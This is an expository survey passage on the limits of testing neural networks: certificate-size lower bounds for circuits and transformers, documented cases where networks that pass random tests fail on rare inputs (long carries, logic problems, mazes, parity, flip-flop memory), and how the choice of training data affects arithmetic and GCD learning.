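*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) sets a stricter standard, which requires at most one wrong answer in a million questions, an explanation of how the network computes the answer, and tests of every known edge case. For five-digit addition, a million questions would include about 45 with the longest carry runs, enough to reveal a network that fails only on those. For ten-digit addition, a network that fails on every carry through seven or more further columns would still meet the one-in-a-million requirement about 99% of the time.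 Edge-case tests therefore become more important as the numbers get longer. Quirke and colleagues trained seven two-layer networks to add five-, six- or ten-digit numbers, with rare carries added to the training data, and report that all seven met the standard.

### Certificates

Each right answer on an edge case rules out every function that is wrong on that input. The next question is how many examples it takes to rule out every function except the correct one.

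How much a perfect score shows depends on which functions the network might compute. Suppose the task is to decide whether a whole number from 0 to 15 is at least 7, and we know that the network computes "is x at least θ?" for some whole number θ. If it outputs no for 6 and yes for 7, θ must be 7, so these two tests show that it is right on all 16 numbers. But if the network might also compute a function that is wrong on exactly one number, we have to test all 16, because the error could be on any of them.

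A certificate is a set of labelled examples that only functions identical to the target can fit, within a stated class of functions. The certificate size is the number of examples in the smallest such set:

cert(f, H) = min { |S| : every h in H that agrees with f on S agrees with f everywhere }

Here f is the target, H is the class and S is a set of inputs with their correct outputs. A certificate always exists, since the whole domain is one. In the example above, enlarging the class without changing the target raised the certificate size from 2 to 16.

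Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, proved that a very small enlargement can have this effect on circuits and transformers. Their argument uses a class that contains many wrong functions, no two of which are wrong on the same input. An example can eliminate a wrong function only if that function gets it wrong, so each example eliminates at most one. Even a carefully chosen certificate therefore needs at least as many examples as there are wrong functions.

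### One extra gate or attention head

To apply the argument, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis had to show that a slightly larger circuit can compute exponentially many wrong functions of this kind. They used threshold circuits, which are networks of gates. Each gate adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set threshold, and 0 otherwise.

A single threshold gate can recognise any pattern of bits. To recognise the pattern 101, for example, the gate checks whether

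x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

The input 101 gives exactly 2, and every other input gives less. In general, the gate adds the bits that should be 1, subtracts the bits that should be 0, and compares the result with the number of 1s in the pattern. If this gate feeds into the circuit's output gate with a large enough weight, it overrides everything else when the pattern appears, and the circuit gives an answer chosen in advance. Otherwise, the circuit works as before.

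Each of the 2ᵗ patterns of t bits gives a different altered circuit. For each pattern, the fixed answer is whichever one is wrong on at least half of the matching inputs. No input matches two patterns, so the error sets don't overlap. This proves the theorem that if a circuit with s gates and at least two layers can compute the target, then the certificate size is at least 2ᵗ within the class of circuits with s + 1 gates and the same number of layers. Since t can be as large as n, the number of input bits, the only certificate in the larger class is the whole domain.

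For example, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis studied circuits that take two n-bit numbers, a and b, and a proposed sum z, and accept only if z = a + b. Two gates are enough. The first outputs 1 if z is too large. The output gate computes z − a − b, subtracts a large number if the first gate is on, and accepts if the result is at least 0. The result is negative if z is too small, negative after the subtraction if z is too large, and 0 if z is correct. A third gate can check whether a equals one particular number and, if so, make the circuit accept any z. There are 2ⁿ choices for that number, so ruling out all these faulty three-gate circuits takes at least 2ⁿ examples, or about 4.3 billion for 32-bit numbers.

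Some functions have small certificates only when the extra gate is not allowed. One such function accepts an input if exactly one of its bits is 1 or if all of them are. For 30-bit inputs, 497 well-chosen examples distinguish it from every other function that two gates can compute in two layers. If a third gate is allowed, distinguishing it takes all 2³⁰ inputs, more than a billion.

The result for transformers uses the same idea. It applies to a simplified kind of transformer with limited numerical precision, in which attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions. The construction adds one attention head in the last layer and six numbers at each position. The new head gives a score of 2 to positions where the input differs from the pattern, 1 where it matches and 0 outside the pattern. If there is any mismatch, the head attends only to mismatches and outputs 0. Otherwise, it attends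 to the matches and outputs 1, which overrides the network's answer. A network big enough to be useful almost always has room for one more head than the task needs, so the theorem's condition is easy to meet. In circuits whose gates take only two inputs, recognising a longer pattern takes more gates, so a few spare gates do less damage.

### Number of mistakes and share of mistakes

Allowing a few mistakes may or may not make certificates small again, depending on whether the tolerance is a number of mistakes or a share of the domain.

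Each altered function above is wrong on at least half of the inputs with its pattern, or at least 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ inputs. Suppose we allow up to 1,000 mistakes on a 30-bit task. With 19-bit patterns, each altered function makes at least 1,024 mistakes, which exceeds the limit, so the certificate has to eliminate all 2¹⁹ of them. That takes at least 524,288 examples. If the limit stays at 1,000, each extra input bit doubles this minimum. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that the growth remains exponential even if the limit grows polynomially with n.

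Guaranteeing an error rate of at most a fixed ε is much easier. For a class of |H| functions, a certificate, meaning a set of examples that rules out every function with a higher error rate, needs at most about ln|H|/ε examples. The argument is similar to the derivation of the 3/n bound. A function with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, so on average fewer than |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ such functions fit them all. Once this number falls below 1, some set of m examples must rule out all of these functions. For networks of moderate size, ln|H| is manageable because it grows roughly with the number of parameters times the bits in each.

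An error rate of ε on n-bit inputs allows ε · 2ⁿ wrong answers, a number that grows exponentially with n if ε is fixed. The 3/n bound, where n is the number of tests, also limits only the share of inputs that a network gets wrong. A perfect score on 10,000 random tests can therefore limit the error rate of a ten-digit adder to 0.03% and still leave room for 3 × 10¹⁶ mistakes among the 10²⁰ possible pairs of numbers.

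### Errors in trained networks

All of these impostor circuits were built deliberately. To find out whether training produces anything similar, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers with about 205,000 parameters to recognise correct sums of two binary numbers. They trained 150 networks at each of 8, 10 and 12 bits, and held out a quarter of all number pairs for testing. Each pair appeared with its correct sum and with every answer that differs from it in one bit, so the networks could not succeed by rejecting only very wrong answers. During training, the networks also had to predict the bits of the sum and the carries.

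The researchers stopped training a network only when it made no errors on two fixed checks, one with training pairs and one with validation pairs. At 10 and 12 bits, each check had 20,000 pairs, or at least 240,000 labelled examples. Then they ran every network on the whole held-out set:

| Bits per number | Held-out examples | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those networks |
|---|---|---|---|
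| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

The number of faulty networks rises steeply, but the test sets grow too. The 12-bit set has about 360 times as many examples as the 8-bit one, so it can expose much rarer errors. The median error rate among faulty networks falls from about 12 per million at 8 bits to about 0.26 per million at 12.

These numbers also fit the 3/n bound. If a network makes no errors on 20,000 validation pairs, the bound limits its error rate to 0.015%, or about 39 of the 262,144 held-out pairs at 10 bits. The worst 10-bit network made 29 errors. At 12 bits, the limit is about 630 pairs, and the worst network made 292 errors. Strictly, the bound doesn't apply, because the researchers repeated the check every 500 training steps until a network passed, which gave each network many chances to pass by luck, but this seems to have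 done little harm here.

The faulty networks mostly failed on different inputs. At 10 bits, no two of the ten had an error in common on the held-out set, so catching all ten takes at least ten examples. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 had no errors in common with one another, and 40 examples are enough to catch all 44. Choosing such small sets requires knowing where the errors are. A tester who draws examples uniformly, without repeats, from the 10-bit test set needs 3,010,601 of them, about 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten networks.

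Most of this huge number is due to one of the ten networks, which made only one error. To have a 95% chance of including the example it got wrong, a tester has to draw 95% of the test set. The number is therefore a fair measure of how hard it is to find the last rare error, but it overstates the effort needed to catch a typical faulty network. For a network with the median of five errors, drawing about 45% of the test set gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

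Testing only the kinds of examples where errors are likely helps somewhat. At 10 bits, 65 of the 72 errors occurred on correct sums or on sums with a wrong bit in one of the three highest positions, which together make up a third of the test set. One would expect more errors there because the highest bits can depend on carries from every lower column. At 12 bits, the same selection contained 80% of the errors in 29% of the examples, but testing only those examples would have missed one faulty network, whose errors were all on other examples.

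### Does training produce the worst case?

The theorem shows that, for any set of examples smaller than the bound, some function in the class fits them all but is wrong on some other input. It doesn't show that training would find that function. The circuits in the proof contain a gate that only makes the answer wrong for one pattern, and ordinary training on correct examples does not favor such a gate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the tendencies of training make certification easier in practice, and they warn that their faulty networks need not resemble the constructed circuits.

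Their own results give some support to the optimistic view. Most of the networks that passed the two checks made no errors on the held-out set: 149 of 150 at 8 bits, 140 at 10 bits and 106 at 12. That set did not include sums with two or more wrong bits, so these networks may still make errors on them. Such sums are probably easier to reject, because the networks compute the bits of the sum before comparing them with the proposed answer, and more than one bit will differ.

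For the 106 clean networks at 12 bits, the test is also much stronger than an ordinary random sample, because it covered a quarter of all pairs. If a network were wrong on k pairs scattered at random over the domain, the test would miss all of them with probability of about 0.75ᵏ, which is below 5% when k is 11 or more. A clean result for a given network therefore suggests that it is wrong on at most about ten of the 16.8 million pairs, for the kinds of proposed sum that the researchers tested. Limiting the number of mistakes in this way, rather than their share, requires testing a fixed fraction of the domain. For ten-digit decimal addition, a quarter of the domain is far too much to test.

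## Do networks that pass random tests fail on other inputs of the same size?

Many do. The theorem by Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leaves open whether ordinary training hides errors in this way, but experiments since 2016 have found networks that do well on a random test and then fail on other inputs of the same size. Most of the best-known experiments predate 2025 and used small or early networks, so their error rates are out of date. The reasons for the failures matter more than the rates, because they depend on the training data and the task as well as the network.

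### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU is a neural cellular automaton, like the grid adders by Zhechev and Walas. The number of updates grows with the length of the input, so a network trained on short numbers can run on long ones. In 2016, Price and colleagues trained Neural GPUs to add 20-digit numbers and tested them on random 100-digit numbers. The networks got every digit right in more than 99% of their answers.

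The researchers then tried sums in which a carry passes through many digits. Most of the networks that added decimal numbers stopped working reliably when a carry had to pass through more than about six digits. The random test was very unlikely to reveal this, because only about four in a million random 100-digit sums contain a carry through seven or more further columns.

To find out how much depended on chance, Price and colleagues trained the decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each network began to get more than half of the sums wrong. For 94% of the networks, this was between 7 and 9 digits. About 5.5% reached at least 33 digits, 1% reached at least 52, and the best reached 112. The researchers estimated from this pattern that it would take about 200 million attempts to find a network that could carry through 1,000 digits.

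Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of those carries. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the resulting networks usually carried correctly through 20 digits but not through 30.

The multiplication networks could multiply random 100-digit numbers with less than 1% error, but they often failed on single digits with a long row of zeros in front. One network got 38 of the 100 possible products wrong. In examples from Price and colleagues, a network multiplies 2 × 2 correctly but gives a string of stray digits when each 2 has 99 zeros in front of it, and it gets 3 × 5 right with or without the zeros. Networks trained from different starting points failed on different padded products, so averaging several networks removed these errors. Averaging did not fix the errors on long carries, because all the networks failed on those.

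Later addition networks trained with extra examples of rare carries have handled long carries much better on numbers of a fixed length. Examples include the networks by Quirke, Neo and Barez and by Zarechnev.

### Two ways of drawing the same logic problems

Long carries are so rare that a random training set contains almost none. A network can also fail on inputs that aren't extreme if they are sampled with a different method.

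In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on small logic problems. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "if smart, then evil", and asks whether a given statement follows. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and it needs up to six steps of reasoning. A simple algorithm called forward chaining solves all of them. It applies every rule whose conditions are already proved, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

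Uniform sampling would be a poor choice here, because over 99.99% of the problems it produces have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The researchers used two other methods. The rules-first method picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, draws the facts and rules, and then works out what follows from them. The labels-first method marks each adjective as true or false, and then draws facts and rules that agree with those marks. Either method can produce any problem in the domain. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, set some aside for testing, and trained one network per method. This table gives the percentage of right answers by number of reasoning steps:

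| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Every problem has a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would be right half the time. On two-step problems, the labels-first network was right 99.9% of the time when the problems were generated the same way as its training problems, and 53.0% of the time when they were generated by the other method. The rules-first network did well on the other method's problems when the proofs were short but failed when they were long.

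Training on both kinds of problems together gave high accuracy on both, with 95.6% at six steps. The researchers then changed the labels-first method slightly, so that its problems tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%.

One shortcut the network used was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer yes. In the rules-first data, the answer was yes for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A network can therefore become much more accurate by counting the rules, without following any of them.

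To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues built a rules-first training set in which the number of rules, up to 80, gave no information about the answer. They had to generate ten times as many problems and throw most of them away. The original rules-first network dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on six-step problems from the balanced set, so it had relied on the number of rules. A new network trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step labels-first problems, up from 57.3%. That is still far from a working algorithm, so other shortcuts probably remained. Removing several at once quickly increases the number of problems needed, to at least 56 times as many for one combination of three such features.

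They conclude that learning to reason from data is difficult in general. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they trained only one type of network, and only on yes-or-no answers without proof steps. But the experiments do show that a network isn't guaranteed to be correct on every input just because every input had some chance of appearing in the training data.

### Mazes with a different starting point

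The training data can also leave out a kind of input altogether. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines two networks that other researchers had trained in 2022 on 50,000 mazes. Every training maze was a 9 × 9 image, had no loops, and started at a dead end, so only one corridor led away from the start. Both networks repeat the same learned block of computation, so they can run for longer on larger mazes.

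One of the networks, DT-Net, solved every test maze when it ran for 3,000 steps. The test had 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. If mazes could vary only in size, this would be good evidence that DT-Net had learned a general algorithm.

Knutson and colleagues then went back to 9 × 9 mazes and allowed starting points with more than one corridor. DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell from 100% to 94%. Both networks did worse as more corridors met at the start, and running them for longer did not help. Adding loops to the mazes also sharply reduced accuracy.

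DT-Net probably fails on mazes with loops because it behaves like dead-end filling. This method solves any maze without loops by blocking off every dead end, then any new dead ends that this creates, until only the path from start to finish is left. A loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in the answer. DT-Net and dead-end filling gave the same output on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, including many where that output was wrong.

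On mazes without loops, dead-end filling and a search for the shortest path always give the same answer. The training data therefore did not distinguish between them, and the network's failure on loops does not mean that it learned the training task badly. DT-Net also got 28 of 100 mazes with open starting points wrong, and these are errors because dead-end filling solves those mazes. It had learned something close to dead-end filling that also depended on the start being a dead end. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in which mazes it got wrong, apart from the number of corridors at the start.

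They also trained new networks on mazes that sometimes had loops. Even a very small amount of looping greatly raised overall accuracy, but it made the networks worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. The researchers could not match the new networks to any known algorithm.

### Strings that differ by one letter

*MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides a broader comparison, with 1,800 tasks. Each task is to determine whether a string of letters belongs to a certain regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. One example is the set of all strings that contain two a's side by side.

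The researchers trained four types of network on each language, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings of 20 to 29 letters. Half of the strings belonged to the language and half did not. One test used new random strings of the same lengths. Another used pairs of strings that differ by a single edit, which means inserting, deleting or changing one letter, where one string belongs to the language and the other does not. They also made both kinds of test with longer strings. Average accuracy over all the trained networks was as follows:

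| Test strings | 20–29 letters | 31–50 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| Pairs one edit apart | 78.1% | 73.4% |

Near-identical pairs lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while longer strings lowered it by only about 5. In two of the 16 classes of language, one of which involves counting in cycles, longer strings lowered accuracy more than near-identical pairs did.

Random strings can be easy to classify. Suppose there are 64 letters and the task is to recognise strings with two a's side by side. All such strings contain at least two a's, but only about 3% of random 20-letter strings without adjacent a's do. A network that only checks for at least two a's would therefore score about 98% on a random test with equal numbers of strings with and without adjacent a's. It would fail to distinguish a string containing "aa" from one containing "aba", because both have two a's.

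The averages include networks trained on only 1,000 strings, and 94.4% is not a perfect score. The experiment is therefore better evidence that random tests overestimate networks' accuracy than that networks with perfect scores fail. Some networks did very well on the harder test. For strings with an even number of a's among 16 letters, a GRU (a network similar to an LSTM) trained on 1,000 strings was right on 99.96% of the longer near-identical pairs. A transformer with the same training data scored 80.92%.

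### Counting instead of flipping

Parity, or whether the number of 1s is odd, is also a case in which researchers have a good idea of the transformer's shortcut. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, which are machines that read one symbol at a time and update a state by a fixed rule:

new state = δ(old state, next symbol)

For parity, the state is a single bit that flips whenever the machine reads a 1. Following this rule through 100 symbols takes 100 sequential steps. A transformer with a few layers performs far fewer sequential steps, so it must find the answer another way.

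Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. The networks had to give the state after every symbol. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs at one or more depths got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. There are about 10³⁰ bit strings of length 100, and the networks saw at most a million, so they had not memorised the answers.

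For parity, a transformer can count all the 1s at once and then convert the count into "even" or "odd". Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the sequence has steps, and they prove that shortcuts can be exactly correct. Counting gives the right answer on every string of 100 bits if the network has learned the correct parity for each count from 0 to 100. But the usual building blocks of a transformer do not alternate between even and odd by themselves, so the network has to learn the parity of each count from examples.

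Random strings rarely have extreme counts of ones. A random string of 100 bits has more than 70 ones about once in 62,000 draws, and 80 or more about once in 1.8 billion. Training therefore doesn't penalize a network that hasn't learned to handle a count of 80. Testing is also unlikely to reveal the problem, because a test set of 2,048 random strings, the size Liu and colleagues used, has only about a 3% chance of including even one string with more than 70 ones.

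Accuracy fell when the share of 1s in the test strings changed, and it fell further as the share moved away from one half. An LSTM made no errors on the same strings, and neither did a transformer trained to write down the state after each symbol. Computing parity by keeping one bit and flipping it at each 1 requires learning only four cases, one for each combination of the current bit and the next symbol. Almost any random string contains all four many times, so a string with 80 ones contains no new cases. The same training data can therefore cover one way of computing parity completely and another poorly.

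### Remembering a single bit

The same five researchers later studied an even simpler task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). The input is a list of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" does nothing, and after "read" the network must output the bit that was stored most recently. For "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0.

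The training strings had 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". The researchers tested each transformer on 1,000 new strings of this kind, which contained 26,508 reads. Except for a few runs whose training had not settled, the networks made no errors. The researchers then tested them on strings of the same length with either 98% "ignore" instructions (sparse) or 10% (dense). The transformers made scattered errors on both, at rates that varied greatly between random starting points and even between moments in the same training run.

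The sparse strings test whether a network can remember a write for longer. For a read late in a string, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions was a write is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, in the sparse strings, compared with 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, in the training data. The dense strings make the latest write harder to pick out, because each contains about 115 writes, compared with only about 26 in a training string.

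Liu and colleagues suggest two weaknesses in the attention mechanism that could cause such errors. Attention gives every earlier position a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the right position has a score g above all the others and there are T positions, its share is

eᵍ / (eᵍ + T − 1)

With g = 5, the right position gets 94% of the attention when T is 10 but only 22% when T is 512, and the rest goes to positions that should not matter. This may do little harm on typical strings, but an unusual mixture of instructions changes the combined effect of the leftover attention. The second weakness is in choosing between writes. In a simplified model, the researchers proved that attention can settle firmly on the wrong write unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

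They trained 10,625 transformers to look for ways to reduce these errors. Forcing attention to concentrate on fewer positions cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but some of the resulting networks concentrated on the wrong write instruction. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no errors on either harder test. An LSTM with less than a hundredth as many parameters, trained on a twentieth as many examples, made no errors in any of 100 runs. The task is therefore easy to learn from the original data, and the errors come from how transformers learn it.

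### Language models adding without tools

Liu and colleagues suspected that similar glitches cause some of the mistakes that large language models make when they calculate without tools. Their examples were a few hand-picked sums from May 2023, in which GPT-4 got eight-digit sums right and 16-digit sums wrong. In more systematic measurements by Bie and colleagues in 2026, carry mistakes at columns summing to 9 or 10 were largely independent of one another, so accuracy should differ between sums of the same length that have different numbers of these columns. A random pair of 100-digit numbers has about 19 of them, but it is easy to build a pair that has 100. If the chance of error at each of these columns were 1%, to take an illustrative figure, a model would get every carry right in 83% of the random sums and 37% of the specially built ones. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and a model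 that runs a program to add the numbers avoids the problem.

### Capacity, shortcuts and drift

A network may fail on unusual inputs because it is too small to carry out the algorithm, it has learned a shortcut that fits the training data, or small numerical errors build up as it computes. These causes call for different remedies.

Zhang and colleagues chose weights by hand that make BERT carry out forward chaining, one step per layer. This network solved every problem that needed up to ten steps, so the trained networks of the same design did not fail for lack of capacity. A severe lack of capacity tends to show up on random tests. One of the 19 automata tracks how five objects are rearranged, and the best transformers with one, eight and sixteen layers got 7.9%, 51.8% and 99.9% of its states right. Some of the difference may come from how hard the shallower networks are to train. A milder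 lack of capacity can be harder to see, as with the one-layer adder by Quirke and Barez.

If a shortcut causes the errors, changing the training data should change them, even when the network stays the same. The errors did change when Zhang and colleagues balanced the number of rules and when Liu and colleagues added sparse and dense strings. If several networks all fail on the same inputs, as the Neural GPUs did on long carries, the data or the design probably leads them to learn the same wrong rule. If they fail on different inputs, as with the zero-padded products, the training data probably doesn't determine the answers to those inputs, so they vary by chance.

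Numerical drift should depend on how long a network runs, as it did in Zhechev and Walas's grid adders. But extra steps never lowered DT-Net's accuracy, and its answers stayed right even though its internal values often kept switching between two states. Its errors at open starting points therefore do not look like drift.

The Neural GPU's failures on long carries are harder to classify. Some networks carried through more than 100 digits, so the design had enough capacity. Random training data contained almost no long carries, which suggests that the other networks learned a shortcut. But a carry signal could also fade as it moves from cell to cell. The designers had tried to prevent this by cutting off values beyond a fixed limit, to make them behave more like exact digits. When Price and colleagues removed the cut-off from their medium-sized networks, the share of runs that scored above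 99% on longer inputs fell from 53% to 45% across 13 tasks. This is weak evidence that fading played some part, and their experiments did not separate its effect from that of the training data.

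## How does the choice of training inputs change what is learned?

If networks fail on long carries because random data almost never contains them, one possible remedy is to change how often each kind of input appears while keeping the number of examples fixed. Each added example of one kind then replaces an example of another, so the change can improve performance on some inputs and worsen it on others.

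### Drawing pairs of numbers

Suppose a program draws whole numbers uniformly from 0 to 9,999,999,999. Nine billion of these ten billion numbers have ten digits, so about 90% of the draws have ten digits, 9% have nine, and 0.9% have eight. About one draw in ten million is below 1,000, so a training set of a million pairs usually contains none. A sum of two single digits, such as 7 + 5, comes up about once in 10¹⁸ pairs.

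A network that has learned long addition doesn't need short sums, since the columns of ten-digit sums already contain every pair of digits. But nobody knows in advance that a network will learn long addition, and the Neural GPUs that could multiply random 100-digit numbers often failed on single digits with zeros in front. Researchers therefore use several other ways of choosing inputs:

| Method | How a program chooses inputs | What becomes common | What stays rare |
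|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over values | Every number in the range is equally likely | The longest numbers | Short numbers, long carry runs |
| Uniform over lengths | Pick a length, then a number of that length | Short numbers | Long carry runs |
| Log-uniform | Pick the number's logarithm uniformly, then convert it back | Short numbers, numbers that begin with 1 | Long carry runs |
| Balanced by category | Keep set proportions of each category, such as each number of carries | Every listed category | Unusual cases within a category |
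| Balanced by output | Pick the answer, then inputs that give it | Rare answers | Unusual inputs that share an answer |
| Edge cases added by hand | Write out difficult inputs, or a pattern for them | Difficulties that someone thought of | Other difficulties |
| Built from failures | Test a trained network and add inputs like those it gets wrong | The network's current mistakes | Mistakes that the search cannot reach |

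For numbers of up to ten digits, sampling log-uniformly gives each length about 10% of the total, and so does picking a length uniformly and then a number uniformly from that length. But within each length, about 30% of log-uniform numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, while the second method makes each leading digit equally likely, at about 11%.

Including more short numbers in the training data can make long carries rarer. A carry that starts in the units column and passes through all nine other columns needs at least one ten-digit number. If a program draws the two lengths uniformly and independently, only 19% of pairs include a ten-digit number. These longest carries then appear about a fifth as often as when the numbers themselves are drawn uniformly, in which case they appear about once in two billion pairs.

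Balancing by the number of carries helps less than one might expect. In a random ten-digit sum, all ten columns carry about 0.2% of the time. If a program gives equal shares to sums with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 carries, that rises to 9%. But in most of these sums, several columns generate their own carries. Given an incoming carry, 55 of the 100 digit pairs produce an outgoing one, and only ten of those merely pass the carry on. The chance that all nine columns after the units do so is

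(10/55)⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

The longest carry run therefore appears in about one in 51 million balanced examples. To make long carry runs common, a program has to choose the run's length first, then fill each of the run's columns with digits that sum to 9.

The right categories depend on the task. One task in *Shattered Compositionality* is to compare two four-digit numbers. When the numbers are drawn uniformly, the first two digits settle about 99% of comparisons, and only one pair in 900 shares its first three digits. The balanced version draws equally from five groups, in which the first 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 digits are made to match. At least 40% of pairs then share their first three digits, so the later digits matter much more often.

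### Balancing digits and carries

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested balanced sampling on sums of numbers with up to three digits. They trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 examples chosen in one of three ways. A random set contains only about one sum of two single digits. The digit-balanced set contains all 100 of those sums, 900 sums whose longer number has two digits, and 9,000 with a three-digit number. The carry-balanced set keeps these proportions and also has 2,500 sums with each number of carries from 0 to 3. All three networks took the same kind of test, 10,000 random sums that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

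| Training data | All sums | Two-digit sums | No carries | One carry | Two carries | Three carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.74 | 96.20 | 95.88 | 98.61 | 98.74 | 94.98 |
| Balanced digits | 98.13 | 99.70 | 98.87 | 98.64 | 98.13 | 95.93 |
| Balanced digits and carries | 98.29 | 99.70 | 98.38 | 97.56 | 99.02 | 98.22 |

Balancing the training data for both digits and carries removed about a quarter of the errors. Errors fell most on sums with three carries, from about 5% to under 2%. Random data had the fewest examples of these sums. Errors on sums with one carry rose from 1.4% to 2.4%, probably because the balanced set contained fewer of them. The networks trained on balanced data got every one-digit sum right, but all of those sums were in their training data. The network trained on random data got 98% of them right with hardly any in its training data.

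The format of the sums affected accuracy more than the choice of sums. Padding numbers with zeros to a fixed length raised accuracy from 88.17% to 97.74%, and writing the answer with its units digit first raised it to 99.97%. Balanced data reduces errors on underrepresented cases, but in this experiment it could not compensate for a format that made carrying hard to learn.

Which inputs are missing from training can matter more than how many. Using the format with the units digit first, Lee and colleagues also trained a network without 500 randomly chosen numbers, about half of the range, and it still got every test sum with those numbers right. When they instead left out only the numbers with a 5 in the units place, a tenth of the range, accuracy on sums with a 5 in that place fell to 66%. The network had seen the digits of the 500 random numbers in the same places in other numbers, but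 it had no examples of adding a 5 in the units column.

### Learning greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both exactly, so for 8 and 12 it is 4. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers to compute it for pairs of numbers up to one million, written as digits in a chosen base. Two random numbers have greatest common divisor k with probability close to

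6 / (π²k²)

The answer is therefore 1 for 61% of random pairs, 2 for 15%, and 100 for only one pair in about 16,000. Because of this imbalance, Charton measured both the share of random pairs that a network gets right and how many of the answers from 1 to 100 it has learned. The second measure uses a test set with about 1,000 pairs for each answer.

With uniformly drawn pairs in base 10, the best network got 84.7% of random pairs right but had learned only 13 of the 100 possible answers. All 13 are products of 2s and 5s, such as 4, 25 and 40, and the last digits of a number show whether it is divisible by them. For any pair, the network gave the largest answer it had learned that divided both numbers, so it answered 5 when the correct answer was 15, and 1 when the correct answer was 7. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the number of learned answers rose to 38 and accuracy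 to 96.8%, but the network still failed on the other 62 answers.

Larger networks did not help. In base 30, a network with about 300,000 parameters got 93.3% of random pairs right, and one with 714 million got 93.4%. Charton then changed the training data:

| Training data | Answers learned, base 10 | Random pairs right, base 10 | Answers learned, best base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 84.7% | 38 |
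| Log-uniform numbers | 48 | 97.6% | 73 |
| Log-uniform numbers and answers | 65 | 94.3% | 91 |
| Uniform numbers and answers | up to 17 | 4% to 81% | 99 |

The runs varied in length, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences in results. In log-uniform training data, 11% of the pairs contained two numbers below 100, compared with about one pair in 100 million in uniform data. Charton suggests that networks memorise these small cases and that this helps them learn the larger ones. Log-uniform training raised the test score even though the test pairs were uniform.

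To balance the answers, Charton's program picked an answer k from 1 to 100 with probability proportional to 1/k, then drew two numbers with no common divisor above 1 and multiplied both by k. This made the answer 100 about 30 times as common as in random pairs and cut the share of pairs with the answer 1 from 61% to 19%. Networks using the best number bases learned 91 of the 100 answers, missing only the nine primes from 59 to 97.

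Accuracy on random pairs fell slightly in most bases, but in base 2 it fell from 94.4% to 16.5%. The base 2 network had not learned the most common answer, 1, and Charton attributes this to a shortage of examples. In another base, the same change produced a network that had learned more of the rare answers.

### When every answer is equally common

Training examples can also be chosen so that all 100 answers are equally common. When networks were trained this way in base 10, their accuracy on random pairs jumped between 81%, 6% and 4% in three successive epochs of 300,000 training examples each.

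The jumps occur because, early in training, a base 10 network cannot distinguish pairs whose answer is 1 from pairs whose answer is 3, 7, 9 or 11. The last digits of the numbers do not reveal these divisors, so the network gives one answer for the whole group. In ordinary data, 1 is by far the most common answer in the group, so the network gives that answer. When all answers are equally common, no choice is better than any other, and the network answered 1 in one epoch, mostly 19 in the next and 73 in the one after that. Whenever it stopped answering 1, it got at least 61% of random pairs wrong.

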